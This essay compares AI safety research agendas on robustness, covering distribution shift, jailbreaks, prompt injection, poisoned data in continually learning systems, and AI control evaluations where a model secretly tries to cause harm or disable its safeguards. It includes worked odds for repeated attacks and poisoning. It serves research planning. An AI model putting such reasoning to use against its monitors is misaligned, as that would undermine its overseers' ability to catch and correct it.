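People who think transformative AI is decades away can more easily regard today's vulnerabilities as signs that current systems only imitate intelligence, and expect them to disappear in systems that really understand their tasks. People who expect transformative AI soon have less reason to expect this, because progress over the previous decade was limited.

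The case for the second outcome relies partly on cryptography, where defenders eventually won. As for the third, people are intelligent and evolved among others who tried to manipulate them, yet some have given up their possessions, and even their lives, to cults. A program can play noughts and crosses perfectly, but nobody knows how to achieve anything similar in an open-ended setting.

The sum of the last two probabilities matters most for choosing research, because it is the chance that the models helping to train and check the first transformative system will themselves be open to exploitation. FAR.AI puts that chance at 80%. Developers could keep outside attackers away by cutting the system off from the internet, but the helper models have to interact with the system they are judging. FAR.AI's preference for fault-tolerant alignment doesn't depend much on the exact numbers, because even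 if the first outcome had a 60% chance, there would still be a 40% chance of relying on vulnerable helper models.

The probabilities date from March 2023, before developers built the classifiers that now protect some leading models. The best-defended models are now hard to break, which is a reason to raise the 20% somewhat. But those defences protect against users with limited budgets, while a main model that trains against a helper gets millions of attempts at the developer's expense.

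FAR.AI also proposed replacing such guesses with measurements, by plotting robustness and capability against scale and comparing the slopes. If robustness rose more slowly than capability, the gap would widen, and waiting for progress would be a bad plan. Howe and colleagues later made part of this comparison for language models. Their results differed between tasks, which suggests that a single probability for all of robustness is too coarse.

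### From accidents to thinking adversaries

Early agendas concentrated on accidents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed five practical problems, one of which was robustness to distribution shift. A cleaning robot trained in offices, for example, might use methods that are dangerous on a factory floor. The paper mentioned security only as a related concern. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) grouped rare, extreme events with deliberate attacks under robustness, and had a separate category, alignment, for models that pursue the wrong goals.

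Current agendas divide the subject in different ways:

| Agenda | Kind of robustness | Stated reason | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems* (2016) | Distribution shift | Accidents matter more as systems act on their own | The system recognises unfamiliar conditions and copes with them |
| *Unsolved Problems* (2021) | Rare events and malicious input | High-stakes uses leave little room for error | Performance under extreme events and unforeseen attacks |
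| Open Philanthropy (2025) | Any input that triggers skilful misbehaviour, and growth in capability | Clumsy failures should fade, while today's safety methods may stop working | Testers playing the opponent can't cause serious harm |
| Schmidt Sciences (2026) | All three | Many current methods change only surface behaviour | Good behaviour lasts in new conditions and under attack |
| DARPA (2026) | Malicious input | Lives depend on systems that enemies will attack | Defences hold against AI attackers that adapt |
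| Casper and Mindermann (2026) | Distribution shift and malicious input, with highly capable systems treated separately | Incidents are increasing, and unreliable AI deters users | Tests in novel conditions and under attack by people and programs |

DARPA defines adversarial robustness as maintaining a system's integrity and performance under deliberate attack from "a thinking adversary", which may be another AI system that sends thousands of probes a second. DARPA wants defences that detect the probing, respond to it and make attacks harder, without making the system useless for its mission. It also wants results that officials can rely on when deciding whether to approve a system. A success rate on a fixed list of attacks isn't reliable enough for that.

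Open Philanthropy has almost the opposite preference. It says in *TAIS RFP* (2025), the detailed guide to its call, that it cares more about inputs that trigger misbehaviour by accident than about attacks. It still funds research on jailbreaks, because a jailbreak can show how firmly training has instilled a rule. For the same reason, it is more interested in rules that a model learned in training than in rules given in a prompt, which are the subject of most research on prompt injection. An attack that matters to DARPA because an enemy could use it may matter to Open Philanthropy mainly as evidence of how well alignment training works.

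In the guide, Open Philanthropy also asks for "competent violations", in which a model effectively pursues a goal that its developers tried to rule out. Invented facts, misunderstandings and honest mistakes don't count, which is close to the distinction between failures of aim and failures of competence. Open Philanthropy excludes these errors because it expects them to disappear as models improve. That is reasonable over the long term, but the best current models still get some easy questions wrong, so a funder concerned with hospitals or payroll systems would have good reason to pay for work on the errors that Open Philanthropy excludes.

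The Singapore Consensus, which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, defines robustness to cover both unfamiliar inputs and inputs designed to cause failure. Casper and Mindermann discuss highly capable systems in a later section on control, because such systems may actively undermine the people and tools that supervise them.

This division fits the way many research teams work, since studying jailbreaks takes different skills from studying oversight. But a team could test a defence on new inputs and against attackers, call it robust by this definition, and never check whether it works on the next model. Schmidt Sciences includes that question in its agenda, asking which interventions remain effective as systems become more capable and autonomous, and at what level of capability new kinds of failure appear.

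Practical considerations also influence these choices. Open Philanthropy says its list favours subjects its grant evaluators know well. It worries that no current approach will work for superintelligent systems, yet it sets a high bar for entirely new approaches to aligning them. It doesn't explain why, but a likely reason is that such proposals are hard to judge. Casper and Mindermann draw attention to research that rivals can share without losing a competitive advantage, such as filters that remove instructions for biological weapons from training data. A problem can therefore rank high because rival companies and countries can cooperate on it, even if other problems would do more harm.

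Agendas also differ in how hard they assume alignment will be. Research on filtering training data, or on classifiers that screen conversations, mostly assumes that models are roughly cooperative and need better training or protection from users. Research on lie detection is more pessimistic, allowing for models that mislead their developers. Research on AI control assumes that the model is trying to defeat its safeguards, and work on formal guarantees also aims to hold in the worst case. "Worst case" here refers to the whole situation, not just the single worst input. A classifier can perform very well against even the worst user inputs and still offer no protection against a model that tries to disable it.

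### Work that serves several kinds at once

Nobody can estimate the value of each option well, so a funder might prefer research that would help with several kinds of robustness. Schmidt Sciences looks for methods that generalise under both distribution shift and adversarial pressure by changing what a model learns, not only what it outputs. If a model behaved well because it had the right aim, that aim could also lead to good behaviour in unfamiliar situations, with manipulative users and in a more capable successor. The experiment that trained Claude on ethical advice gives this idea some support, though it didn't include attackers or much stronger models.

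In a control evaluation, one team builds a system for getting useful work out of a model, and another plays a model that is secretly trying to cause harm. Open Philanthropy considers these exercises relevant to misaligned models, prompt injection and poisoned training data, since a monitor may be able to block a dangerous action without identifying its cause.

A method used for several purposes may be good at none of them. Control evaluations usually require the attacker to succeed before being caught, which suits a misaligned model that its developer can shut down after one failed attempt. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the monitor catches the rest, that model succeeds only 1% of the time. An outsider who can make 300 attempts at prompt injection, with the same chance per attempt, has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A system that passes a control evaluation may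 therefore do badly against repeated prompt injection.

Sometimes the requirements conflict. DARPA wants systems that keep learning from new data while in use, because retraining is often too slow when conditions change. An attacker could exploit this by feeding the system misleading data. Suppose a code reviewer moves a share r of the way towards the newest data each day. After n days, it has covered

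1 − (1 − r)^n

of the distance. With r at 20%, it makes 89% of the adjustment to a new programming language in ten days, but five days of poisoned data move it 67% of the way to where an attacker wants it. With r at 2%, the attacker gets only 10% of the way, but the reviewer makes just 18% of the adjustment to the new language. No single value of r handles both problems well. DARPA therefore asks for methods that can distinguish harmless shift from planted data, but an attacker will try to make the two look alike.

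Conflicts also arise within a single kind of robustness. FAR.AI's essay cites evidence that protecting an image classifier against small pixel changes can make it more vulnerable to spatial changes such as rotation.

The objection is strongest against training methods, which have to meet every requirement with one set of model parameters. It is weaker against monitoring and access limits, which a developer can add without changing the model, and weaker still against research on measurement. A funder could support general methods but require separate results on shifted data, against an attacker who adapts, and on a stronger model than the one used in development. Most academic groups would find the last requirement difficult to meet because they lack access to leading models. *AI Forge* describes a plan to give university researchers this access and the computing power to use it.
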